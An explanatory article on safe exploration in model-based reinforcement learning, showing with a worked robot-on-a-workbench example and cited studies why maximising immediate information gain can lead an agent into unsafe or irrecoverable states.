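# Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning: why maximising immediate information gain can lead an agent into unsafe states

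## How a learning agent decides what to explore

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent is usually a program that controls a machine or a simulated body. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first learns a model that predicts what each action will do, then plans or trains inside that model. The model's accuracy depends on the agent's experience, so the agent has to explore by sometimes taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Safe exploration means doing this without damaging the agent or its surroundings. This is difficult because the agent often learns most from the actions whose consequences it knows least about.

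Engineers have studied this conflict since at least 1960, when the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed dual control, the theory of controlling a system whose characteristics are unknown at the start. His controller must control the system as well as present knowledge allows while also probing it to improve later control, and the probing can make the present control worse. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem backwards from its end, gives the best compromise in principle, but the computation is often impractical, so engineers have mostly used approximations.

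Exploration can also cause damage. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They worried that a badly chosen exploratory action may destroy the agent or trap it, and that common exploration methods, which try actions at random or assume that untried ones are good, make no attempt to avoid this. They added that exploring coherently over a long period could do more harm than acting at random. The term was already in use, for example in the title of Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), and Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed to a sizable literature on the problem.

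### Acting, modelling, planning

Picture a small two-wheeled robot on a workbench, learning how its own motors respond to voltage. Its *state* is everything that matters for what happens next: its position on the bench, its heading, the speed of each wheel. An *action* is a pair of voltages, one per motor, held for a moment. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that follows from using it. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number for how well the task is going. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, perhaps with some randomness, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the field's standard formal setting. The usual aim is a policy π with the largest expected discounted return:

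J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical model-based loop called PETS. In the workbench example, the robot drives about and stores every state, action and next state, then fits a model to these transitions. From its current state, it uses the model to predict the rewards of many candidate voltage sequences. It executes only the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then plans again from the state it reaches. It adds the new transitions to its stored data and repeats the cycle.

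Learning a model can reduce how much experience an agent needs. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard methods that learn without a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) points out that a model can also make learning safer, because the agent can use it to predict an accident before it happens, whereas a model-free agent typically has to have some accidents first. But predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction and the errors compound.

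### Two kinds of uncertainty

To decide what to try next, the robot needs an estimate of how uncertain its model's predictions are, as well as the predictions themselves. Two kinds of uncertainty can look alike from outside. Suppose the robot has only used voltages between 1 and 3. Its uncertainty about what 9 volts would do is *epistemic* because it comes from a lack of data, and a few trials at 9 volts would remove most of it. Now suppose sawdust on one corner of the bench makes the wheels slip by an amount that varies from moment to moment. The resulting uncertainty is *aleatoric*, which means it comes from randomness in the system itself and more trials would not reduce it.

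A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives, for every input x (here a state and an action together), a predicted mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for the unknown function. The modeller first chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) for how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other; it is usually large for neighbouring inputs and close to zero for distant ones. Given measured values **y**, with noise of variance σₙ², and a prior mean of zero, the predictions are

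μ(x) = **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the kernel values between x and each measured input, K holds the kernel values among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Close to the data, the subtracted term is large, so the variance is small. Far from the data, that term approaches zero and the variance returns to k(x, x), its value before any measurement. The second formula does not contain the measured values **y**, so with the kernel fixed, the robot can compute in advance how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty.

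Gaussian processes learn quickly from little data, but Chua and colleagues note that they scale poorly to many dimensions and often use kernels that model discontinuous motion poorly, such as the jolt when a foot or wheel strikes something. PETS instead uses an ensemble of five neural networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. The networks agree where data are plentiful but can disagree far from the data, and their disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. Each network also outputs a variance meant to capture aleatoric noise. This variance cannot replace the disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data.

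Much of the theory of safe exploration assumes that the model is *calibrated*. In *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) define this to mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays within β·σ(x) of the predicted mean at every input and after every round of data, where σ(x) is the model's stated uncertainty at input x and β is a known scale factor. Gaussian processes meet this condition for a rich class of functions. Neural networks are not guaranteed to meet it, though Sukhija and colleagues report that correcting their stated uncertainty often works well in practice.

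### Information gain

Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a probability distribution is; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The information gain of an observation is the entropy it can be expected to remove from the agent's uncertainty about its model:

information gain = H(model | data) − E[H(model | data and new observation)]

The expectation is there because the agent has to decide before it sees the outcome. The quantity is also the mutual information between the model and the observation. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number comes out the other way round:

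information gain = H(observation | data) − E[H(observation | model)]

This second form is usually easier to work with because it involves the entropy of a prediction rather than that of a whole model. The first term is the robot's total uncertainty about what it will see next. The second is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the robot knew the model perfectly. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part, which is the information gain. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same split to tell a source of noise from an unexplored part of a map, since prediction error is high at both but information gain is high only at the unexplored part.

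For a Gaussian process the calculation is short. Before a measurement at x the unknown value has variance σ², hence entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²). Afterwards its variance is σ²σₙ²/(σ² + σₙ²). The difference between the two entropies is

½ ln(1 + σ²/σₙ²)

If the noise is the same everywhere, the information gain depends only on σ² and increases with it, so the most informative test is the one with the largest epistemic variance. That is why so many algorithms use variance, or ensemble disagreement, in place of information gain. The entropy of the prediction can also replace it under the same condition. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) shows that with fixed noise, the term subtracted from this entropy to give the information gain is constant, so maximising the entropy also maximises the information gain.

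When the noise varies, the stand-ins come apart. Take some invented figures for the robot's wheel speed, in centimetres per second:

| Test | Epistemic standard deviation | Noise standard deviation | Entropy of prediction (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 volts, bare bench | 0.5 | 2 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| 9 volts, bare bench | 10 | 2 | 3.74 | 1.63 |
| 2 volts, sawdust | 0.5 | 20 | 4.41 | 0.0003 |

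A robot that maximises entropy spends its time in the sawdust. If it maximises information gain instead, it tries 9 volts but soon moves on, because a second trial at that voltage would yield only 0.34 nats.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that rewarding surprise and rewarding information gain can lead an agent to opposite choices. Their example is an imaginary machine with an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At startup the agent chooses permanently between an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a display that keeps producing random digits and colours by a known rule. Rewarding surprising observations selects exactly the policies that skip the inspection, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, whereas rewarding information gain selects the inspection. Joseph and colleagues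 found a similar effect in three simulated mazes with an added source of random distraction. The success rate of the methods without an ensemble fell almost to zero, while the two methods that used ensemble disagreement kept solving the mazes.

An ensemble of M networks can yield at most ln M nats of information, about 1.6 for five networks, because the agent can learn only which member fits best. Joseph and colleagues note that a single observation may use this up, which is one more reason to work with variances. It also matters what the information is about. In Belikov's example, every throw of a fair die gives ln 6, or 1.79, nats about which face is up, but an agent that already knows the die is fair learns nothing more about how dice behave.

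### Choosing a test and getting to it

The agent chooses what to explore using an *acquisition function*, which scores how useful it would be to observe a given state and action next. The agent picks the state and action with the highest score. One such score is the information gain about the model. Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the information gain about the trajectory that the best policy would take, so a robot whose task is to cross the bench need not study the bench's far corners. An agent with a task can also add the information gain to its ordinary reward as an information bonus, as in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022).

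The idea comes from active learning and experimental design, where the experimenter may test any point at any time. Mehta and colleagues likewise let the agent query any state. One of their motivating cases is a fusion plasma simulator, which can start from any state but can take an hour to simulate 200 milliseconds. On their five control problems, the method needed between 5 and 1,000 times less data than other model-based methods. They also cite theoretical bounds on the number of samples needed for problems with finitely many states. These bounds grow in proportion to the number of states when the agent can query any state, and with the square of that number when it must reach each state through its own actions.

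Sukhija and colleagues call it unrealistic to query a physical system at an arbitrary state and action; one can only run a policy and record the resulting trajectory. To learn how its wheels brake from full speed, for example, a robot must first reach full speed, passing through all the states in between. Each test also determines where the next one begins.

Greedy choice maximises *immediate* information gain, the gain from the next step alone. Mehta and colleagues concede that acquisition functions are greedy and need not be optimal over a fixed budget of tests. They give the usual defence, which is that information gain is submodular: a measurement adds less the more the agent already has, so a sequence of greedy choices is often a good one. This argument works best when the same tests stay available after every choice. It is weaker for a moving robot, because each step changes which tests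 are available, and a robot that has driven off the bench can run none. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues described the danger in the 2020 paper that introduced the safe-learning method SAMBA. Even if the agent sums information over the whole trajectory that an action starts, that sum contains no term for damage.

### Costs, budgets and states with no way back

Damage therefore needs a measure of its own. One could fold it into the reward as a penalty, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objection: an agent charged 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere, or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. The common alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*, for which the usual reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It keeps two accounts. Besides the reward there is a safety cost c(s, a), a number charged for unsafe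 behaviour, and a budget d, the most of it that a policy may accumulate:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

During exploration, an information bonus can replace the reward in the first expression. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit that the constraint has to hold in the real system. The agent does not know that system, so it can only check the constraint against its model.

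The budget also limits only the average cost. If a fall from the bench has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05 per run, a policy that falls once in twenty runs stays within the budget, even if the first fall breaks the robot. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that an expected budget guarantees nothing about any single trajectory. One remedy, in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to convert the remaining budget into a limit on the cost of each action.

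An *unsafe state* is one that violates a stated safety constraint, such as when the robot has fallen to the floor. An *irrecoverable state* may not violate a constraint yet, but no action can prevent a later violation. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not hit the pedestrian in front of it but is too close and too fast to stop. They use "unsafe" for both kinds of state. The engineer can usually list the violations in advance, but listing the irrecoverable states requires knowing the dynamics, which the robot is still trying to learn.

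A state can also be irrecoverable in a milder sense, when the agent can never get back from it. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift. They observe that most exploration guarantees assume *ergodicity*, the property that some policy leads from any state to any other, but most physical systems lack it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds the case of an agent that reaches a safe state and finds no safe action there. A robot wedged in a groove of the bench, for example, is undamaged but can no longer learn.

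An agent can learn a safe policy through unsafe exploration. For example, a robot might fall two hundred times during training and never again afterwards. In a simulator, only the safety of the final policy matters, but if there is only one physical robot, a fall can break it before it has learned a policy. Exploration sometimes also continues after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents whose network weights stay fixed after training but which still adapt to new tasks by using the history of their own attempts. Such an agent must stay within its safety budget while it is still learning how the task works.

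## A worked example: when the most informative step is the wrong one

An agent that seeks information can end up in a harmful state because it plans too few steps ahead, because its objective leaves out harm, or because its model is wrong about where an action leads. The following example separates these causes by changing one thing at a time. Its numbers are invented, and it treats each information gain as fixed and known in advance, although in practice successive measurements overlap and yield less and less information.

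The workbench robot has two options for its next five steps. It can take the careful route, moving slowly along the bench, trying a new voltage at each step and gaining 0.4 nats each time. Or it can drive off the end of the bench at full power, which yields 1.0 nat immediately because the robot has no data on how it moves at top speed. How much it can learn afterwards depends on what lies below. The discount factor is 0.9.

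### A pit with nothing left to learn

Suppose first that there is a pit below the bench. The fall wrecks the robot, which can neither get out nor learn anything more. An agent that maximises immediate information gain still jumps, because jumping has a gain of 1.0 and the alternative has a gain of 0.4. The table shows what happens when the agent takes more steps into account. The last column is for a later variant in which the robot lands on gravel.

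| Steps counted | Careful route (nats) | Jump into the pit (nats) | Jump onto gravel (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 1.000 | 1.450 |
| 3 | 1.084 | 1.000 | 1.855 |
| 4 | 1.376 | 1.000 | 2.220 |
| 5 | 1.638 | 1.000 | 2.548 |

Over two steps, jumping into the pit still has a higher total than the careful route. Over three steps its total is lower, at 1.0 against 1.084, and over all five steps the careful route's total is 1.638. The greedy agent measured the right quantity but added it up over too few steps.

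Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out the general rule. The value q of an action a, after a history h of earlier actions and observations, is

q(h, a) = g(a | h) + γ E[v(h′)]

Here g is the immediate information gain, h′ is the history after the agent sees the result, and v(h′) is the value of the best action available from there. The value v is zero in the pit. Sun and colleagues proved that an agent that always takes the action with the largest q maximises the information it can expect to gather.

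They also interpret the discount factor γ as a survival rate, so the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of being removed from the environment after each step. At γ = 0.9, that probability is 10 per cent. In the example, jumping again gathers more information over five steps if γ falls below about 0.64, which means the chance of removal after each step is above about 36 per cent.

Maximising immediate information gain can make exploration less efficient even where nothing is dangerous. *Information Gain Is Not All You Need* (2025) compared ways of choosing where a mapping robot should go next in an office environment, with ten runs for each method. The robot that maximised information gain left behind more than twice as many frontiers (unvisited boundaries between mapped and unmapped space) as a robot that always drove to the nearest one. Its total path was also longer, and its mapping was no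 faster at the beginning and slowed down as the run went on.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) points out that efficient exploration in reinforcement learning may need actions that bring neither immediate reward nor immediate information. Here, even if the first step of the careful route yielded zero nats, the route would still be worth 1.238 nats over five steps, more than the jump into the pit.

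### A damaging place that stays informative

Now replace the pit with a bed of gravel. Grit gets into the gears and does damage at every step, but the wheels slip in ways the robot has never recorded, so it gains 0.5 nats at each of the next four steps. The jump is then worth

1.0 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 2.548

The unsafe step has the highest information gain at every horizon, and its lead grows from 0.6 nats when the agent counts one step to 0.91 when it counts five, so looking further ahead does not help. The planner's calculation is correct, but damage does not reduce the total it computes. The far-sighted robot avoided the pit only because being wrecked would have stopped it from gathering data.

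Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including video games, with the agents' own prediction error as the only reward. Prediction error measures surprise rather than information gain, but neither accounts for harm. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, so death was just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents did avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. In a game where death led somewhere new, the same reward would have favoured dying.

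Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested agents that planned over many steps in a grid world with deadly lava and ice that made them slip at random. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought only information gain discovered the most, but it often died by sliding off the ice into the lava. This happened partly because its measure of information didn't account for the fact that experience could never make the ice predictable. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a poor estimate of what the agent can learn from the effect of an objective that ignores harm.

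Mantiuk and colleagues then added a reward for empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions determine what happens next. The agent with both rewards discovered more per death, while an agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started and never died. Empowerment helped because the agent had little control in the deadly parts of this grid. It does not measure harm, so it would not protect the agent in dangerous places where it had more control.

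A more direct repair is to subtract a penalty for risk. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, study robots that map hazards such as fire, mines or unsafe terrain, where the most informative path may also be the one most likely to destroy the robot. In the simplest version of their score, each path is worth

information gain − η × probability of failure

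The weight η sets how many nats of information the designer would give up to avoid a failure that would otherwise be certain. The preference switches from the informative, risky path to the safer one when η exceeds the difference in information divided by the difference in risk. On the gravel, where the jump is certain to do damage and the careful route does none, that threshold is 0.91 nats. If the agent's model put the chance of damage from the jump at one in ten, η would have to exceed 9.1 to prevent it. The designer has to choose η without guidance from the information measure.

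In large simulations where a failure ended all further sensing, Srivastava and colleagues found that planning for information alone still did well on the amount of information gathered. Planning with scores that included risk could reduce the robots' exposure to hazards and the number of robots lost.

### Not knowing which it is

The robot has never been over the edge, so it may not know whether the pit or the gravel is below. Let p be the probability it gives to the pit. The expected value of the jump over five steps is

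p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 2.548 = 2.548 − 1.548p

This is more than the careful route's 1.638 nats whenever p is below about 0.59. The robot therefore chooses the jump even with a 50% chance of destruction, when the jump is worth 1.774 nats.

This calculation counts the 1.548 nats of information that the robot would have collected on the gravel as lost if it falls into the pit, but assigns no value to the robot itself. Looking further ahead increases the loss, because the robot would miss more future data. An agent that counts three steps jumps whenever p is below 0.90. If the bench and the gravel kept yielding information at the same rate forever, the threshold would fall to one third, so the robot would still accept a one-in-four chance of destruction.

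The designer may also decide not to count a fatal accident as a loss of future information. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, argue for this in games. They give the example of a player who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If a game over reduced all future returns to zero, the player might become too cautious, even though dying only means playing through the early part again. When they let the agent's exploration bonus continue past a game over, the agent found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. This is sensible for a game that restarts, but for a robot with one body it would remove the only reason the robot in the example had for avoiding the pit.

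### A limit on risk, and a wrong model

Suppose the designer now adds a rule forbidding any action with more than a 5 per cent probability of landing the robot below the bench. The jump is certain to land it there, so the rule excludes the jump and the robot takes the careful route, whether it expects a pit or gravel and however much it could learn by jumping.

Srivastava and colleagues include a rule of this form among the methods they compare. For Gaussian processes the approach is called safe active learning, and *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) states it as

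next test = the x with the largest σ(x), subject to P_unsafe(x) ≤ α

where P_unsafe(x) is the probability that a test at x is unsafe, and α is the limit. The rule needs no exchange rate between nats and damage.

However, the agent calculates P_unsafe from its model. Suppose the robot has driven only at low speed, and its model wrongly predicts a 3 per cent chance of going over the edge at full power. This is below the limit, so the rule permits the jump. The wrong model causes the accident, since the agent has looked far enough ahead and its objective accounts for harm.

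A model that is right about most points can still be wrong about the ones an agent chooses to test. The experiments in *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) require a predicted probability of safety of at least 0.977, which places the limit two standard deviations from the mean. The paper notes that this figure applies to points drawn independently at random, whereas in active learning the acquisition function picks the points. An acquisition function that favours high uncertainty sends the agent where its model has the least data and is therefore more likely to be wrong about safety. The risk also accumulates over repeated tests. If each of thirty independent tests has a 2.3 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 50 per cent.

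A wrong model also undermines planning over many steps. The far-sighted robot avoids the pit only if its model predicts that learning will stop there. A robot that has never been in a pit may model it like any other unexplored place. If that model predicts 0.4 nats at each step after the fall, the same as on the bench, the jump appears to be worth 2.238 nats over five steps, and the robot drives into the pit. Similarly, the formula that Srivastava and colleagues use for the information along a path counts the observations from every cell in full, even though the robot may be destroyed before it reaches the later ones, so the risk has to enter through the separate penalty or limit.

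### Why avoided places keep looking informative

The robot's first trial at 9 volts on the bare bench yielded 1.63 nats, and an eleventh would yield only 0.05. Suppose that a first trial anywhere on the bench would also yield 1.63 nats, and that the robot measures each part ten times except for a strip along the edge, which it avoids for safety. The strip still offers 1.63 nats, about 34 times as much as anywhere else, so the robot's caution has made it the most informative place to measure next. Measurements near the strip would reduce the difference, but only as far as the model generalises between nearby places.

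Sun and colleagues proved a similar result for problems with finitely many states. If an action has S possible next states, then after n trials the expected information gain from another trial is less than (S − 1)/(2n) nats. For an action with two possible next states, that is under 0.01 nats after fifty trials, while an untried action keeps its full initial value. They also showed that if every state remains reachable from every other, an agent that uses their approximate method to plan for information gain tries every action in every state infinitely often. That includes actions that do damage, as long as the agent survives them.

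In *SAMBA*, Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues (2022) apply this argument to safety. An agent that avoids unsafe regions collects little data there, so its model remains uncertain about them, and a method that seeks high entropy sends the agent back towards them. When they compared acquisition functions, the entropy-based one encouraged exploration into the unsafe area, increasingly so with more samples. They also remark that the action with the most immediate information gain can lead to unsafe states.

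Burda and colleagues trained an agent with the random network distillation bonus, which rewards novelty, and it behaved in much this way. Once it had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it kept returning to dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers tentatively suggest that it did this because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience compared with safer ones.

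Avoidance also keeps mistakes in the model from being corrected. Psychologists and management researchers call this the hot stove effect. Someone who has one bad experience with an option stops trying it and never finds out whether that experience was unusual. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias arises even when a bad impression only makes people sample the option less often. A robot with a safety rule has the same problem. It may enter a place where its model underrates the danger and find out by accident, but it stays away from a place where its model overrates the danger, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. Its uncertainty remains high both in the harmless place it avoids by mistake and in the place that would destroy it, so it cannot tell from uncertainty alone which is safe to visit.

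## Planning for information over many steps, without a safety rule

The robot on the workbench avoided the pit once it counted the information it would gain over three steps instead of one. Researchers have made the same change to agents that learn about simulated machines, without adding a safety rule. They mainly wanted to know whether looking further ahead gives a better model from the same amount of data, and it usually does.

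### One step against fifteen

Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, compared the two on five simulated machines. Their agent considers sequences of M actions. For each sequence, it uses the mean prediction of a Gaussian process to work out which states the machine would pass through, then adds up the entropy of the model's prediction at each step:

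H(x₀, u₀) + H(x̂₁, u₁) + … + H(x̂ₘ₋₁, uₘ₋₁)

Here x₀ is the current state, each u is an action and each x̂ is a predicted state. H(x, u) is the entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²) at that state and action. The agent takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, updates its model and plans again. With M = 1, the agent is greedy. The far-sighted agent used M = 15, or 10 for the half-cheetah. A third method did not use the model and switched the machine's inputs between two levels in a pseudorandom pattern. All three methods collected the same number of data points.

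| Machine | Error, greedy | Error, random pattern | Error, planned | Coverage, greedy | Coverage, random pattern | Coverage, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 10.5% | 22.1% | 46.4% |
| Two-link arm | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 16.4% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 68.2% | 67.4% | 74.8% |
| Unicycle | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 51.9% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
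| Half-cheetah | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 67.1% | 50.7% | 69.1% |

The error is the model's root mean square prediction error over a region of interest, and coverage is the share of that region the machine visited. Planning gave a lower error than greedy choice on every machine. On the pendulum, the greedy agent's error was seven times that of the planning agent, and even the random pattern did better than greedy choice. A plausible reason is that a weak motor needs several well-timed pushes to swing a pendulum high, and the agent learns little from the first one. Planning's advantage over greedy choice was much smaller on the double pendulum, and on the two-link arm the random pattern did as well as planning.

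Because information gain is submodular, greedy choice has a guarantee when the agent can test any point. If an engineer places sensors one at a time among a fixed set of sites, always taking the site with the largest immediate gain, the total information is at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues explain that this proof does not carry over to a moving machine. They also tried picking the most uncertain point anywhere and steering the machine towards it. On the pendulum, this gave four times the error of planning. The method leaves out what the machine could learn on the way, and the machine may miss the target because the model that steers it is still poor.

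Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, measured how much having to travel between states slows an agent's learning. They compared a greedy agent with an imaginary one that could place itself in any state before each action. Greedy choice is optimal for the imaginary agent. In worlds of ten states with random transition probabilities, the two learned almost equally fast. The gap was widest in mazes of 36 rooms, where thirty transporters in the walls all led to the same room. In these mazes, the greedy agent learned no faster than one that acted at random, while an agent that planned ten steps ahead learned much faster than both.

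### Planning for disagreement

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Their method, MAX, scores each state and action by how much the networks disagree about the result:

u(s, a) = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

This is the second form of the information gain, with the networks representing the possible models. The agent trains a policy inside its own model with u as the only reward, and each imagined step uses the outcome predicted by a randomly chosen network.

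Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states. The agent started near one end, and in about half the states the actions "left" and "right" had swapped effects. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two established reactive methods, which favour new transitions only after coming across them, had tried 40 per cent after 60 episodes. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end within 12,000 steps, when reactive methods were about halfway. One of those methods used the same measure of disagreement as MAX but learned only from transitions it had already experienced. Its slower progress suggests that MAX explored faster because it planned. However, these experiments compare planning with reacting, so they do not show how much a longer planning horizon improves on a shorter one.

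### When two steps reveal the same thing

Both methods add up the information gains along a plan as if what the agent learned at one step did not affect what it could learn at the others. Shyam and colleagues report that, in the chain, the agent therefore planned to loop between two uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones. Every planned visit counted in full, although the first would have removed much of the uncertainty.

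The chain rule of information corrects this. For two observations y₁ and y₂,

gain(y₁ and y₂) = gain(y₁) + gain(y₂ given y₁)

In a longer plan, each step counts only for the information it would add beyond the stored data and the plan's earlier steps.

In the earlier wheel-speed tests, a first trial at 9 volts yields 1.63 nats and a second yields 0.34. Suppose the robot could follow the first trial with an unrelated sharp turn instead. With an epistemic standard deviation of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 2, the turn would yield ½ ln(1 + 16/4), or 0.80 nats.

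| Two-step plan | Gains added separately (nats) | Gain by the chain rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 volts, then 9 volts again | 3.26 | 1.97 |
| 9 volts, then a sharp turn | 2.43 | 2.43 |

A planner that adds the gains separately repeats the same test, while one that uses the chain rule makes the turn. For a Gaussian process, the joint gain also has a compact formula:

½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²)

Here K holds the model's current variances and covariances at the planned tests. For the two trials at 9 volts, this is ½ ln(26 × 26 − 25 × 25), which is again 1.97. The subtracted product, 25 × 25, measures the overlap between the two tests and is zero if they are unrelated.

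Overcounting can also make a dangerous place seem more informative than it is. In the gravel example, the robot expected 0.5 nats from each of four steps on the gravel. If it learned everything about gravel from the first step, the jump would be worth 1.45 nats instead of 2.55. The robot would then choose the careful route, worth 1.64 nats, provided the information from that route's own steps did not overlap. But it would stay on the bench only because it had little to learn from the gravel, not because the jump was dangerous.

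Sukhija and colleagues base their method, OPAX, on a proof that a sum of the separate uncertainties at each step is an upper bound on the average information gain. But a plan that repeats itself can raise this bound by more than it raises the information gain.

Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, ran the same planner with the joint gain and with the sum of separate gains. The joint version needed fewer samples on all five control problems. The difference was small for balancing a pole on a cart (131 samples against 141) and larger for the pendulum (21 against 36). On the harder of two plasma-control problems, the joint version succeeded after 201 samples, while the summed version had not succeeded after 500.

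### Rewarding only what is new

The joint gain is easy to compute for a Gaussian process but intractable for a deep network. The Conditional Information Gain reward, or CIG, which Joseph and colleagues published in May 2026, approximates it with an ensemble. The agent imagines 15 steps inside its learned model, and five networks each predict the outcome of every step. Let δₖ(t) be the difference between network k's prediction at step t and the average prediction. For every pair of steps j and t, the method computes

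K(j, t) = average over the networks of δₖ(j) · δₖ(t)

For a single step, K(t, t) is the networks' disagreement. For two different steps, K(j, t) is large if the networks disagree in the same way at both, which suggests that both steps would settle the same question. The score for the whole trajectory is

log det(K + σ²d I)

where σ² is the noise variance and d is how many values each network predicts. This score splits exactly into a reward for each step:

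r(t) = log[K(t, t) + σ²d − **k**ᵀ(K₍earlier₎ + σ²d I)⁻¹**k**]

Here **k** lists the values K(j, t) for the earlier steps j, and K₍earlier₎ holds the values of K for each pair of those steps. The subtraction has the same form as in the variance formula for a Gaussian process, with the earlier steps of the plan in place of measured data. Suppose the networks disagreed about the 9-volt trials as much as the Gaussian process was uncertain about them. With variances measured in units of the noise variance, the first trial would score ln 26, or 3.26, and the second ln(26 − 25²/26), or 0.67. These are twice the gains of 1.63 and 0.34, because the score leaves out the factor of ½.

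One observation can use up all the information that five networks can yield, so Joseph and colleagues reduce each pair of steps to a single number. The score can then reward all 15 steps, but it is no longer a strict bound on the information gain. When they tested a four-legged robot in a maze without this reduction, the robot's coverage stopped growing early in training.

The experiments compared CIG with six other exploration rewards on twelve tasks. The closest alternative was Plan2Explore, the method of *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), which uses the same ensemble but rewards the disagreement at each step separately. In a row of seven rooms connected by doors, CIG reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore during training. Its lead in coverage was largest when a robot arm had to rearrange three cubes, a task in which successive steps often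 give the agent the same information. But Plan2Explore finished exploring a small tabletop scene sooner, and in one maze a method that simply spreads its visits widely succeeded about twice as often as CIG.

The comparison with Plan2Explore does not isolate the effect of the chain rule, because CIG also takes a logarithm and adds a noise term. A separate test in the four-legged robot's maze comes closer to isolating it by removing the subtraction for overlap. The robot still learned steadily, but more slowly. The scores on all twelve tasks measure success or coverage, so they reflect the learned model's accuracy only indirectly.

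### Simulations in which nothing breaks

These studies support planning as a way to learn more from a given amount of experience, but their scores did not count harm, and the simulations contained little that could cause it. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues assumed their machines were stable, made sure they had enough damping, and started every run from a stable resting position. In Joseph and colleagues' continuous-control tasks, each episode lasted 1,000 steps whatever the robot did. Shyam and colleagues used flipping the half-cheetah over as a test of how well it had explored, though repeated flips might badly damage a real running robot. Mehta and colleagues included a route past lava among their problems, but scored it by the number of samples the agent needed.

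The results also suggest that planning for information over many steps may be more dangerous than greedy exploration. On the pendulum, the greedy agent visited only about a tenth of the region, while the planner visited nearly half. If parts of the region had been harmful, the planner would probably have been more likely to enter them. OPAX, which also plans for information over whole trajectories, violated safety constraints when later researchers tested it on tasks that had them.

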